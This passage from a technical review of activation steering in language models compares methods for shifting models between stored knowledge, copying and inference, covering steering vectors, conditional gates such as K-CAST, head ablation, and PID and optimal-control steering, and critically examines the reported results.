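The prompts may also have produced some of the asymmetry. Each one included an instruction to copy the shortest exact answer from the passage if it contained one and otherwise to use the model's own knowledge. A vector that restores recall has to overcome this instruction, while one that induces copying reinforces it. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may have shaped the mechanism they studied.

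The strength of 30 also needs explaining. As with the reasoning direction, α = 1 already covers the distance between the two averages, so α = 30 pushes thirty times as far. Such a large push may prevent later layers from using the false word at all, in which case deleting the sentence would work just as well. Adding a random vector of the same length at the same tokens would help test this, but Farahani and colleagues describe no such control.

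Larger models do not show the same asymmetry. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* computed a vector for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights by subtracting the average activation for questions with a conflicting passage from the average for the same questions without a passage. It then steered only the final token of the prompt, a position Farahani and colleagues had found too late for restoring recall. Its main test, NQ-Swap, pairs questions with passages in which a wrong answer replaces the right one. The table gives the share of responses that contained only the stored answer or only the passage's answer, before and after steering toward that answer.

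| Model | Stored answer | Passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

Steering toward stored knowledge produced a larger gain than steering toward the passage in three of the four models, and also in three of four on a second dataset. Control vectors from random splits changed almost nothing, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. The two studies differ in model size, prompt instruction and how they compute the vector, and any of these could explain why they found different asymmetries.

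How well a model knows the subject probably also affects steering. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) steered code-writing models between stored knowledge and conflicting information in the prompt, and success varied with the task and the model. The models moved toward the prompt more readily on a task that relied on knowledge they had probably seen less often in training.

Steering can also target individual features instead of using one average difference. A sparse autoencoder is an add-on network that splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) finds that steering many of these features together works less well because they are redundant. Steering only the most important chains of features improved accuracy by 18% on average over the best method that steers many features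 together.

### One dimension in one layer

An earlier study, *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024), learned its direction by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. It gave models a question, a passage with a false claim, and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to rely only on it. It measured pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gives the stored answer under the first instruction and the passage's answer under the second, so a model that always copies the passage scores zero.

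They first fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples of the task. To find where the model encodes the instruction, they ran the same passage and question with each of the two instructions and transplanted attention outputs at the final token from one run into the other. Transplanting the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answers seemed to enter the residual stream later, with layer 24 important for both answers. This suggests the model first encodes which source to use and then loads the corresponding answer.

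Next they froze all the weights and used gradient descent to find a direction u of length one at layer 16. They trained it so that swapping only the component along u between two runs would switch the answer. With u fixed, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component to a constant c:

h' = h − u(u·h) + cu

They set the activation's component along u to c, using c = 6 to favor the passage and c = −6 to favor stored knowledge. For example, if activations had two entries and u were (1, 0), an activation of (1, 4) would become (6, 4) or (−6, 4). Unlike adding αv, this formula gives every activation the same component along u.

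With this intervention and no instruction, the fine-tuned model reached 83% pair accuracy, compared with 95% when given explicit instructions. Intervening on one dimension of one layer thus produced most of the instruction's effect. The original Llama reached 73% with the same direction, well above its score with written instructions. Its weights never changed, but finding the direction required a fine-tuned copy and a further round of gradient descent.

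Similar directions worked in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The constants were 150 and −100 for Gemma but only −5 and 5 for Mistral.

### The same method with pictures

A picture can also contradict what a model has stored, for example by showing the Eiffel Tower in a desert. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, applied the method to six small open models that accept images. They fine-tuned each model on questions about places and times, learned a direction in the fine-tuned version, and used it in the original. The table gives average pair accuracy on five kinds of question.

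| Condition | Pair accuracy with images |
|---|---|
| Original models, written instructions | 14.7% |
| Original models, learned direction, no instructions | 37.7% |
| Original models, random direction, no instructions | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuned models, written instructions | 52.7% |

The score of 37.7% is modest, since a model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the rival answer, and guessing at random on each half of a pair would get both right 25% of the time. Under a stricter rule that required the model to write the right answer, steering raised the average from 8.2% to 17.9%.

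The random direction scored 5.9%, which shows that the gain depends on the learned direction. Without an instruction in the prompt, a direction with no effect should score near zero, because the model's preference stays the same in both halves of a pair and the pair fails. The low score therefore does not mean that the random direction damaged the models.

With images, the original models followed the evidence when they should have 45.7% of the time and ignored it when they should have 68.9% of the time. When a sentence stated the same false fact, they followed it 73.9% of the time. How easily models copy evidence therefore depends on its form, and a result from text may not carry over to images.

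### Suppressing word-for-word recall

Recall can also mean reciting training text, which creates privacy and copyright problems. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B for the opening lines of 40 well-known novels. In each of 100 experiments, they steered the model at one of three layers, using a random sparse autoencoder feature at a random strength. Strong steering sharply reduced the overlap with the real opening lines at every layer, and no particular feature stood out. When steered with a feature related to cats, the model answered a request for the opening of a Harry Potter novel with remarks about the phrase "meow".

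Random features can thus stop a model from reciting, which confirms the need for a random-vector control. Steering also made the text considerably less fluent, with perplexity averaging 1.9 times that of unsteered text. The ratio was higher for steering at layer 9 (2.2) than at layers 20 or 31 (1.8).

Steering made the model recite less in experiments by Suri and colleagues, but it did not improve the model's reasoning. On Boolean expressions, dates and logical deduction, steering layer 31 left scores close to the unsteered level, and strong steering of layer 9 lowered them. Suri and colleagues suggest that strong steering makes the model rely on general patterns instead of memorized text, but these results do not support that.

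*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) presents a more selective method. It compares the probability that a model gives each token of a training text with the probability from a reference model that has seen less of that text. For the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models may predict "is", but only a model that has memorized the sentence predicts the digits. The method uses the tokens with a large gap to compute one direction that detects memorized text and another that corrects it. The correction then applies only to tokens where the detector gives a strong reading, and it no longer needs the reference model.

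A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given its opening, reproduced the rest exactly. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, the share of memorized sequences fell from 89.31% to 6.96%. The model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, as its perplexity on test text rose from 19.46 to 29.15.

Zhang and colleagues' results on GSM8K come closest to testing whether weaker recall improves reasoning. They fine-tuned two models of about one billion weights or fewer on GSM8K problems, and moderate steering then slightly improved how well the models predicted held-out solutions. They infer that memorization had been masking a more general ability. But a model can assign a higher probability to a written solution without being able to solve the problem. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the method reduced reproduction of GSM8K answers from 99.7% to 53.8%, but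 the measure of useful performance also fell, from 0.982 to 0.777.

### Copying is not inference

Steering that weakens recall does not necessarily make the model infer the answer instead. In the pencil problem, a model that relies more on the prompt could copy the 13, and a model disrupted by strong steering might give almost any answer.

Inference also depends on recall. Suppose a passage states that the capital of France is London, and the question is which river flows through the capital of France. Recall alone gives the Seine. Copying gives London or something else in the passage. Inference gives the Thames, but only if the model recalls that the Thames flows through London. The model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is the capital of France and still use the one about the Thames. A vector that suppressed all stored knowledge would suppress both facts, and none of the vectors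 above was designed to distinguish them.

A model can score higher on tasks that depend on the prompt for more than one reason. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* reports that a steering direction computed from simple factual conflicts also helped with retrieved documents, long conversation histories and explicit rules. Some of these tasks may need inference, but a model could also improve by finding the right sentence more often or following instructions more closely.

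### A test with three different answers

To test inference from a counterfactual passage, a researcher needs questions like the one about the river, where recall, copying and inference each give a different answer. The inferred answer should not appear anywhere in the prompt. Without steering, the model should give the stored answer when there is no passage, and it should make the same inference correctly when the passage doesn't contradict its stored knowledge. The researcher can count each kind of answer before and after steering and compare the changes with those produced by random vectors. If steering changes the answer from the Seine to London, it has induced copying, and only an increase in answers of "the Thames" would be evidence of inference.

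Two of the test sets that Minder and colleagues used come close to this. One requires an extra step. For example, if a passage says that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, the model has to infer that Tunis is in France. But France is the only country in that passage, so a model could answer correctly by copying it.

The other set redefines a number. With the passage "5 = 9", the expression (5 + 1)/2 should equal 5 instead of 3. Arithmetic is a better test because the answer usually requires a calculation, although in this example the answer already appears in the prompt. With "5 = 7", recall would give 3, copying would give 7 and inference would give 4.

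The fine-tuned Llama did slightly worse on the extra-step questions than on questions whose answer the passage states, and much worse on arithmetic. Steering along the learned direction matched or beat written instructions on both sets, so steering can help a model use a false premise. But pair accuracy does not show which wrong answers the models gave. Minder and colleagues also found that models did better when the passage contained the final answer, as in "(5 + 1)/2 = 7", than when it changed only one step, as in "5 + 1 = 8". They leave open how well a model can use the passage within a chain of reasoning.

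The image study provides similar evidence. Its questions about number and weight require a step beyond recognising a colour or background, such as judging from a balance which of two objects is heavier. With written instructions, the original models scored 2.8% on number and 0.5% on weight. Steering and fine-tuning also improved scores least on these two kinds of question. When a sentence stated the conclusion outright, the scores were 60.4% and 29.2%. Li and colleagues required an immediate answer to every question, so the models could not write out the extra step first.

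## Deciding for each input whether to steer

A steering vector with a fixed α pushes every input in the same direction, so it fails when a set of questions contains inputs that need opposite corrections. Hong and colleagues could vary the direction only because they already knew which benchmark each question came from.

Suppose a model has to judge 100 valid and 100 invalid arguments, and it gets 70 of the valid and 80 of the invalid ones right, for a total of 150. A push toward the answer "valid" might change these counts to 85 and 65, and a push toward "invalid" might change them to 55 and 95. The total stays at 150 in both cases. Pushing the model toward the correct verdict on each argument would give 85 + 95 = 180. A gate, the rule that chooses the push for each input, could achieve this, but it would have to detect whether each argument is valid, which is the task the model was given.

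### Arguments that set logic against belief

Valentino and colleagues built their gate for this kind of task. They made about 16,000 syllogisms of four kinds by filling 27 logical forms with nouns from WordNet, a database that records facts such as that every apple is a fruit. The table shows each kind with examples and results from *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, which uses a similar set. The last column gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B when it answers directly.

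| Kind | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines | 100% |
| Valid, implausible | All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats | 28.7% |
| Invalid, plausible | No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines | 80.8% |
| Invalid, implausible | All dogs are labradors; some labradors are not canines; so no dogs are canines | 93.1% |

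The content effect measures how much plausibility affects these verdicts. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* averages the accuracy gain from a plausible conclusion on valid arguments and the gain from an implausible conclusion on invalid ones. For Qwen2.5-7B this is ½[(100 − 28.7) + (93.1 − 80.8)], or about 42 points.

Valentino and colleagues use a different average, which combines the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the gaps between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. This average also rises when a model favours one verdict regardless of content. A model that always answers "valid" is right on every valid argument and wrong on every invalid one, so two of the three gaps are 100 points. If all three gaps have equal weight, its content effect is 66.7, the same as for a model that judges only plausibility. On the first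 measure, the model that always answers "valid" scores 0 and the one that judges only plausibility scores 100. A fall in Valentino and colleagues' measure can therefore mean that a model stopped favouring one verdict, even if content sways it as much as before.

### A constant push and a few examples

Valentino and colleagues tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion weights. They computed a steering vector from 2,400 training arguments by subtracting the average activation for wrong verdicts from the average for correct ones. They added it at the last token of the input, in the third quarter of the layers, where probes could best detect both validity and plausibility. They then tried α from −3 to 3 on 2,400 test arguments.

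They also tested whether four worked examples in the prompt would remove the bias without steering. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by the content effect.

| Model | Direct answer | Best constant push | Four examples, no push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 / 44.0 | 73.6 / 6.4 | 57.2 / 45.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8 / 17.5 | no gain | 72.8 / 28.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 / 8.5 | 83.3 / 1.9 | 84.6 / 15.3 |
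| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75.7 / 14.4 | 77.8 / 12.9 | 51.9 / 65.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3 / 7.1 | no gain | 86.4 / 13.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9 / 5.4 | 89.9 / 1.0 | 89.8 / 9.4 |

The examples lowered accuracy in six of the eight models and raised the content effect in six. With them, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored almost exactly the same as a model that always gives the same verdict.

Asking a model for written steps works better than showing it examples. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, written steps reduced the content effect in nine of ten models with 4 to 32 billion weights, and all ten then scored above 89%. But the benefit depends on the model. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) multiplies accuracy by one minus the belief bias, the accuracy gap between arguments where logic and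 plausibility agree and those where they conflict. On this score, written steps raised Gemma 2 9B from 51.8 to 69.9 but Mistral 7B only from 30.2 to 34.3.

Steering every input with the same α helped Llama 3.2 1B most. Its starting scores, 58.2% accuracy and a content effect of 44, suggest a strong bias toward one verdict, which a constant α can correct across all inputs. On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B the best α was 0, meaning no steering. Valentino and colleagues found that a negative α generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and a positive α on invalid ones, so on these two models the gains on one kind of argument presumably did not outweigh the losses on the other.

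### From condition vectors to nearest neighbours

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced conditional activation steering, or CAST. The original method uses one vector to recognize a condition and another to change behaviour. It adds the second vector only when an activation's similarity to the first crosses a threshold. The user has to choose which layer to check, the threshold, and whether steering starts above or below it, and the results are highly sensitive to these choices.

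Valentino and colleagues adapted the method so that the condition sets the sign of the push:

1. Average the activations of the valid training arguments to get one condition vector, and those of the invalid ones to get another.
2. Run the model on a new argument and record the activation at the last token of the input.
3. Compare that activation with both condition vectors by cosine similarity.
4. Add −αv if the "valid" vector is closer, and αv otherwise.

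Averaging can destroy information the gate needs. Suppose activations had two entries, with valid arguments clustered around (1, 0) and (0, 1) and invalid ones around (1, 1). The average of the valid arguments is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as (1, 1). A new valid argument at (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both averages, so CAST cannot classify it, even though every training argument nearby is valid.

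The nearest-neighbour version, K-CAST, stores all the training activations with their labels, +1 for valid and −1 for invalid. For a new argument it finds the k stored activations with the highest cosine similarity and adds up their labels. With five neighbours, of which four are valid, the sum is +3 and the gate's verdict ŷ is +1. The intervention is

h' = h − ŷ·α·v

so a verdict of "valid" produces the negative push that favours valid arguments. The gate decides once per argument, before the model answers, while other gates decide again at each token that the model writes.

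Valentino and colleagues tested both gates on the two models that a constant push had not helped.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy | Content effect | Qwen 2.5 3B: accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.8% | 17.5 | 85.3% | 7.1 |
| CAST | 81.0% | 15.7 | 85.9% | 4.4 |
| K-CAST | 92.6% | 4.0 | 85.3% | 5.2 |

K-CAST raised Llama's accuracy by almost 15 points. It left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and slightly reduced Qwen's content effect. The evidence that K-CAST improves verdicts therefore comes from one model with 3 billion weights.

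### Is the gate answering the question?

K-CAST first predicts whether an argument is valid and then pushes the model toward that verdict. Let g be the share of arguments that the gate classifies correctly, a₊ the model's accuracy when the push favours the right verdict, and a₋ its accuracy when the push favours the wrong one. Then

steered accuracy = g·a₊ + (1 − g)·a₋

If the push always decides the verdict, a₊ is 1 and a₋ is 0, so the steered accuracy equals g. A gate that is right 92.6% of the time would then explain Llama's whole result, and the model would contribute nothing after the gate had read its activations. If instead correct pushes always succeed and wrong ones do no harm, a₋ stays at the unsteered 77.8%. A gate that is right only two thirds of the time would then also produce 92.6%, and most of that accuracy would come from the model. Valentino and colleagues give no accuracy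 for the gate alone, so their result is consistent with both cases.

Other evidence suggests that steering can determine the model's verdict. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* computed a vector by subtracting the average activation before the answer "invalid" from the average before "valid". Adding or subtracting this vector once in a late layer, always against the model's own verdict, flipped nearly every verdict in all ten models. Valentino and colleagues used a different vector and steered at somewhat earlier layers, but the sign of their α also favours one verdict or the other.

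A classifier for validity is also enough to solve this kind of task. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a public competition on syllogisms, scored systems on accuracy and content effect together. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the competition's English dataset as 960 syllogisms balanced across the four kinds. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) extracted each syllogism's form with a parser and a language model, then looked it up in a table of the 24 classically valid forms. Their system scored a perfect 100 on the English part of the competition.

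K-CAST has the advantage that its gate uses the model's own activations. Llama may have worked out validity internally before plausibility overrode it, in which case the gate recovers an inference the model had already made. Alternatively, the activations may only preserve the pattern of "all", "some" and "no", and the gate may be matching that pattern to labelled examples of the same forms. In that case, the gate would work like Fu and colleagues' table, but stored as vectors.

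The most informative control would score the gate's verdicts as answers on the same 2,400 test arguments. If the gate alone gets about 92.6%, steering adds nothing to a classifier that someone could use without the rest of the model. If it gets 80%, steering draws on something the gate lacks. Checking the arguments the gate misclassifies would show whether the steered model repeats its mistakes. Another test would keep some logical forms out of the training set, so that the gate could not find a neighbour with the same form.

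The method of Maraia and colleagues raises the same question in a less obvious way. They trained small add-on networks, called Abstractors, to predict from the activation for "All flowers need water" what the activation for "All X need Y" would be. The frozen model then reads the argument a second time while the method blends the prediction â into its activations:

h' = (1 − α)h + αâ

The steering strength increases over the course of the argument and is highest at the last token. Across six models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the average bias-penalized score rose from 58.1 to 97.0, about the same as with fine-tuning.

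Each push depends on the input, but no explicit gate labels the argument as valid or invalid. The Abstractors still learn to classify validity, because training rewards predictions that resemble abstract arguments of the same validity and penalizes resemblance to those of opposite validity. One result suggests that this classification affects accuracy. If the method only made models treat arguments about flowers as they treat arguments about X and Y, steered accuracy should be roughly no higher than the models' accuracy on the abstract versions. In English, it was 4% to 17% higher. Maraia and colleagues attribute the excess to reduced noise, but the validity labels used in training would produce it too.

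### How the best α was chosen

Valentino and colleagues report the best result from their sweep of α. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, so they seem to have picked α by its performance on the test arguments. All the best values of α are multiples of 0.3, which suggests they tried 21 values from −3 to 3.

With 2,400 arguments, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Picking the best of 21 settings could add about a point by chance, which might explain Qwen 2.5 7B's gain from 88.9% to 89.9% but cannot explain Llama 3.2 3B's 15-point gain.

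The choice matters more for their headline measure, accuracy divided by content effect. For Qwen 2.5 7B the ratio rose from 16.5 to 93.7, a 468% improvement, mostly because the content effect fell from 5.4 to 1.0. A content effect of 1.9 instead of 1.0 would have halved the new ratio, and random variation alone could produce that difference. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) similarly warns that the competition's combined score can penalize accurate systems too heavily for tiny content effects in small samples. Maraia and colleagues avoided part of the problem by choosing α on separate validation data.

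### Other tasks

Valentino and colleagues applied the syllogism vectors to two other reasoning tests. ProntoQA requires deductions from several premises. Rulebreakers tests whether a model notices when a formally correct inference conflicts with the facts.

| Model | ProntoQA | Rulebreakers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6% → 53.6% | 40.2% → 38.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2% → 52.2% | 92.0% → 85.6% |
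| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.6% → 56.4% | 88.2% → 88.2% |

ProntoQA has two possible answers, and Llama and Qwen scored close to chance with and without steering. Only Gemma showed some skill without steering, and its score fell by ten points with it. The same vector had reduced Gemma's content effect on syllogisms from 8.5 to 1.9. Some loss on Rulebreakers is unsurprising, since the task requires factual knowledge and the vector is meant to weaken the influence of content. These tests used constant steering, so they didn't measure how K-CAST's gate transfers.

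Cho and Kweon (2026), in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, built their own version of that gate and tested it on questions about logical fallacies. The gate decided at each token whether to steer, and it steered on 98% of them, which was almost the same as steering constantly. The probability margin in favour of the valid option shrank from 3.96 to 0.74 points in Qwen3-8B and from 4.87 to 4.00 in Llama 2 7B. Cho and Kweon attribute the failure to the gate's reference examples, which were short conclusions that did not resemble the text of the task. Their gate differs from K-CAST, which always steers and chooses only the sign, but any nearest-neighbour gate depends on stored examples that resemble its inputs.

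Cho and Kweon then made syllogisms that did match the reference examples. Removing the direction for believability raised Qwen3-8B's score from 97.5% to 100%, a gain of one syllogism out of 40. Llama 2 answered "no" to every syllogism, with or without steering.

### Conditions that do not contain the answer

A gate cannot give away the answer if its condition concerns something else. In Kalajdzievski (2025), *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation*, the gate follows a rule of the form "if P, then Q". P could be "this is a maths problem" and Q "write out the steps". The method computes a sensing vector p from inputs with and without P, and a separate steering vector q from outputs with and without Q. The addition to the activation is

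q·σ(p·h − b)

where σ is 1 if the number in brackets is positive and 0 otherwise, and b is a threshold.

Separating the two vectors lets an experimenter measure the sensor and the push individually and see which needs work. Suppose the sensor fires on 90% of maths problems, and the model writes out steps in 80% of those after the push. If it also writes steps in 30% of the problems the sensor misses, it writes steps in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 75%, of all the problems. Kalajdzievski reports gains from as few as 100 training examples, and one of the applications is triggering written steps on GSM8K. Such a gate cannot supply the 39 in the pencil problem, so a better score would have to come from the model's own steps.

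A second variant leaves out σ and b. The addition is then q(p·h), and the layer's output Wh + q(p·h) equals (W + qpᵀ)h. A developer can replace the weights W with W + qpᵀ, but then the model is no longer frozen.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* steers every argument with the same debiasing vector, so the vector carries no information about which verdict is right. The vector is the average activation when a model judges validity minus the average when it judges whether a statement is true. At α = 1.5, it cut the content effect of Qwen2.5-32B from 34.8 points to 7.2 but raised accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they were spread more evenly over the four kinds of argument.

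### Switching off heads and experts

A gate can also act on parts of the network, such as the attention heads that recall stored facts, by switching them off. This would be useful only if those heads do little else. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) split questions into 3,402 small steps and labelled each with one of eight functions. "Recall" meant using stored knowledge, and "retrieval" meant finding information in the text. They trained probes to find the heads most closely associated with each function, then multiplied those heads' output by about 0.001. The table gives the share of answers that stayed close to the original.

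| Heads suppressed | Llama 3.1 8B: retrieval | Recall | Qwen3-8B: retrieval | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7% | 83.8% | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Recall heads | 75.3% | 38.4% | 71.2% | 30.3% |

Suppressing the recall heads left retrieval mostly intact in both models. But in Llama, suppressing the retrieval heads damaged recall more than suppressing the recall heads did. Ma and colleagues tested how suppressing one function's heads affects the other only for recall and retrieval, so these results concern the use of stored knowledge versus the prompt, not inference. When they suppressed Llama's recall heads throughout a chain of steps, it scored zero on the later inference steps. A gate that switched off recall would therefore have to still allow the model to recall the facts that an inference needs.

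Fartale and colleagues measured recall and reasoning separately and found that either could get worse while the other did not, though they used only 60 questions. They found a preference for one or both kinds of task in 583 of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B, about 74%. Ma and colleagues, using a different measure, found that fewer than 7% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B mattered for the eight functions they studied. It is unclear which heads a gate should control because these estimates are so far apart.

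Switching off heads to stop memorized answers may remove the wrong ability. In one task in *Reason to Rote* (2025), disabling any of four important heads greatly reduced generalization but affected memorized answers less. In a second task, some heads mattered mainly for reasoning and others mainly for memorization, which is the separation a gate needs.

Strengthening heads has had much less effect than suppressing them. Ma and colleagues pushed the calculation heads along the direction from wrong to correct answers and tested four models on 100 GSM8K problems. Three models' scores rose, from 82 to 84, 64 to 66 and 91 to 92, and the fourth stayed at 94. Gains this small could easily be chance, and the results include no random push for comparison. Suppressing the same heads had lowered the scores to between 34 and 38.

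Mixture-of-experts models already contain a gate, a router that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) found that words such as "Suppose" and "Which" repeatedly went to the same small group of experts in two such models, while technical terms spread over many others. A controller might therefore be able to strengthen the common group or block some of the others. But an expert that receives the word "Suppose" may be handling grammar rather than inference. *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025) proposes steering the thinking of such models through two experts without further training. Longer thinking can also improve recall, so a test of expert gates would need separate scores for recalled facts and for inferences from invented premises.

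## Feedback while the model generates

K-CAST chooses the sign of the steering once, based on the argument, and takes no further readings as the model generates. That works for a one-word verdict, but a written solution can run to hundreds of tokens, and a model that starts the pencil problem with the correct 13 may revert to 12 halfway through. A controller that takes a new reading after every token can steer harder when the reading drops and ease off when it recovers.

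### A controller with three terms

The standard rule for this in engineering is the proportional-integral-derivative controller, or PID controller. It works from the error e, which is the target minus the current reading, and adds three terms:

push = K_P × e_now + K_I × (sum of all errors so far) + K_D × (e_now − e_previous)

The engineer chooses the three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to errors that persist, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing.

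Suppose a sensor measures how far a model's activation extends along a desired direction. The target is 1.0, the readings at three successive tokens are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the gains are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Reading | Error | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.11 |

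The derivative term is 0 at the start because there is no earlier error. After that it is negative because the error is shrinking, and it weakens the push, which at full strength would carry the reading past the target. Open-loop steering would have kept the push at 0.48 throughout.

The controller includes an integral term because a proportional push alone leaves the reading below its target. Suppose the target is 1, the reading would stay at 0.2 without steering, and each push raises it by the size of the push. With only the proportional term and a gain of 0.5, the reading r settles where r = 0.2 + 0.5 × (1 − r), which is about 0.47. It can't settle at the target because the push would be zero there, and the reading needs a constant push to stay above 0.2. A larger gain narrows the gap, but if the reading responds one token late, any gain above 1 makes it swing more and more widely. The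 integral term keeps growing until the error is gone. Its drawback is overshoot, because the accumulated sum is still large when the reading reaches the target.

Eshraghi and colleagues steer a language model with a proportional and an integral term. They express each reading in standard deviations from its average on calibration text, so a setpoint of 0 corresponds to a typical reading and a higher setpoint to a stronger tendency. Their integral term is a running average of the error that mostly reflects the last 1/β tokens, about ten if β is 0.1. A drift that lasts several tokens therefore causes more steering than a single low reading. But if the error stays constant, the running average levels off at that error instead of growing as a full sum would, so this loop can also settle short of its setpoint.

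The clearest comparison between fixed and adjusted steering comes from robotics. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, an unsteered robot model completed 71.37% of its simulated tasks. Strong fixed steering cut that to as little as 1.8%. In one task, it lifted the arm so high that the mug hit the top of the microwave. When a PID controller adjusted the steering, success stayed close to the unsteered level. A controller trained by reinforcement learning reached 73.88% while steering height and 76.12% while steering speed.

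The robot loop can measure the quantity it controls, such as the height of an arm, but nobody has an equivalent way to measure inference. According to the robot work, a property such as speed depends on several time steps and can't be computed in one forward pass. Whether a model is inferring an answer is probably also a property of this kind.

### PID Steering measures the training prompts

Nguyen and colleagues brought the full PID rule to activation steering in October 2025, under the name PID Steering. Their controller runs across the model's layers instead of across tokens. In place of the error it uses r(k), the difference at layer k between the average activation on prompts with the wanted property and the average on prompts without it. The vector that they add at layer k is

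u(k) = K_P r(k) + K_I × (sum of r over earlier layers) + K_D (r(k) − r(k−1))

The sequential version of PID Steering computes these vectors one layer at a time. It adds the push for one layer to the activations of the unwanted prompts, runs the next layer, and measures how much of the difference remains. The vector for layer 12 therefore takes into account how the pushes at layers 1 to 11 changed the average. This feedback happens only once, on the training prompts. At run time, PID Steering applies the stored vectors without measuring anything on the live input.

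They justify the extra terms with the same argument as the example above. They prove that proportional steering leaves a remainder whenever prompts differ from the average in ways the vector does not capture. With the proportional term alone, the remainder levelled off above zero in both a randomly initialized 150-layer model and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding the integral term removed it after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term made the overshoot smaller.

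Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on toxic language, on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests that it was trained to refuse) and on the style of generated images. Toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama 3 8B. The sequential method with only a proportional term reached 0.68% and 1.21%, so most of the reduction does not come from the new terms. On 1,000 prompts, adding them means about two fewer toxic continuations for Gemma and five fewer for Llama. In jailbreaking, PID Steering beat a plain difference of averages by about two points in four of the five models in the main comparison and by almost six in the largest, Gemma 2 27B.

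None of these tests was designed to improve reasoning. The jailbreaking experiments used a miniature version of GSM8K only to check for side effects, and steering lowered the score in all five models by 0.3 to 4 points.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) steers a music-writing model with a controller that works across tokens instead of layers. At each generation step, the controller computes a new steering strength, between zero and a fixed maximum, based on what the model has written so far.

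### Optimal control with live readings

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) write in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that earlier steering methods "make limited use of true online feedback". They describe PID Steering as effectively open-loop, for the reason given above.

Their own sensor measures the projection of the live activation h onto a unit vector v at every layer. The target is a chosen multiple of the average difference between the two sets of training prompts at that layer. With v = (1, 0) and a target of 1, an activation of (0.3, 2) has an error of 0.7 and an activation of (0.9, 2) has an error of 0.1. Adding the error times v would bring both projections to the target. Minder and colleagues used this formula to set a component to a constant, and Skifstad and colleagues prove that it gives the smallest change that reaches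 the target.

The smallest change at one layer may still be a poor choice for the whole model, because the next layer can amplify the push or cancel it. So they approximate each layer by a matrix A that describes how a small deviation going in comes out. They then use the linear quadratic regulator, a method from the 1960s that weighs deviations from the target against the size of the pushes. A case with one number shows the idea. Suppose the current deviation is 1 and the regulator minimizes

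(push)² + (A × deviation + push)²

The best push is −A/2, where A is the factor by which the layer would multiply the deviation. The regulator therefore pushes by −1 if the layer would double the deviation and by −0.25 if the layer would halve it.

The researchers solve the full problem once, before use, which gives a matrix K for each layer. At run time the push is the live error multiplied by Kv, which takes little compute. The shortcut works only if A is similar for different prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity of A across prompts, scored from 0 to 1, reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but only around 0.5 in the middle ones, even for prompts about the same subject. Hong and colleagues' reasoning direction separated questions most clearly in middle layers, so the approximation may be weakest where a controller for reasoning would act.

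The loop also corrects the final token's activation from layer to layer but starts afresh with each new token, so it does not add up the errors if a model drifts over twenty tokens.

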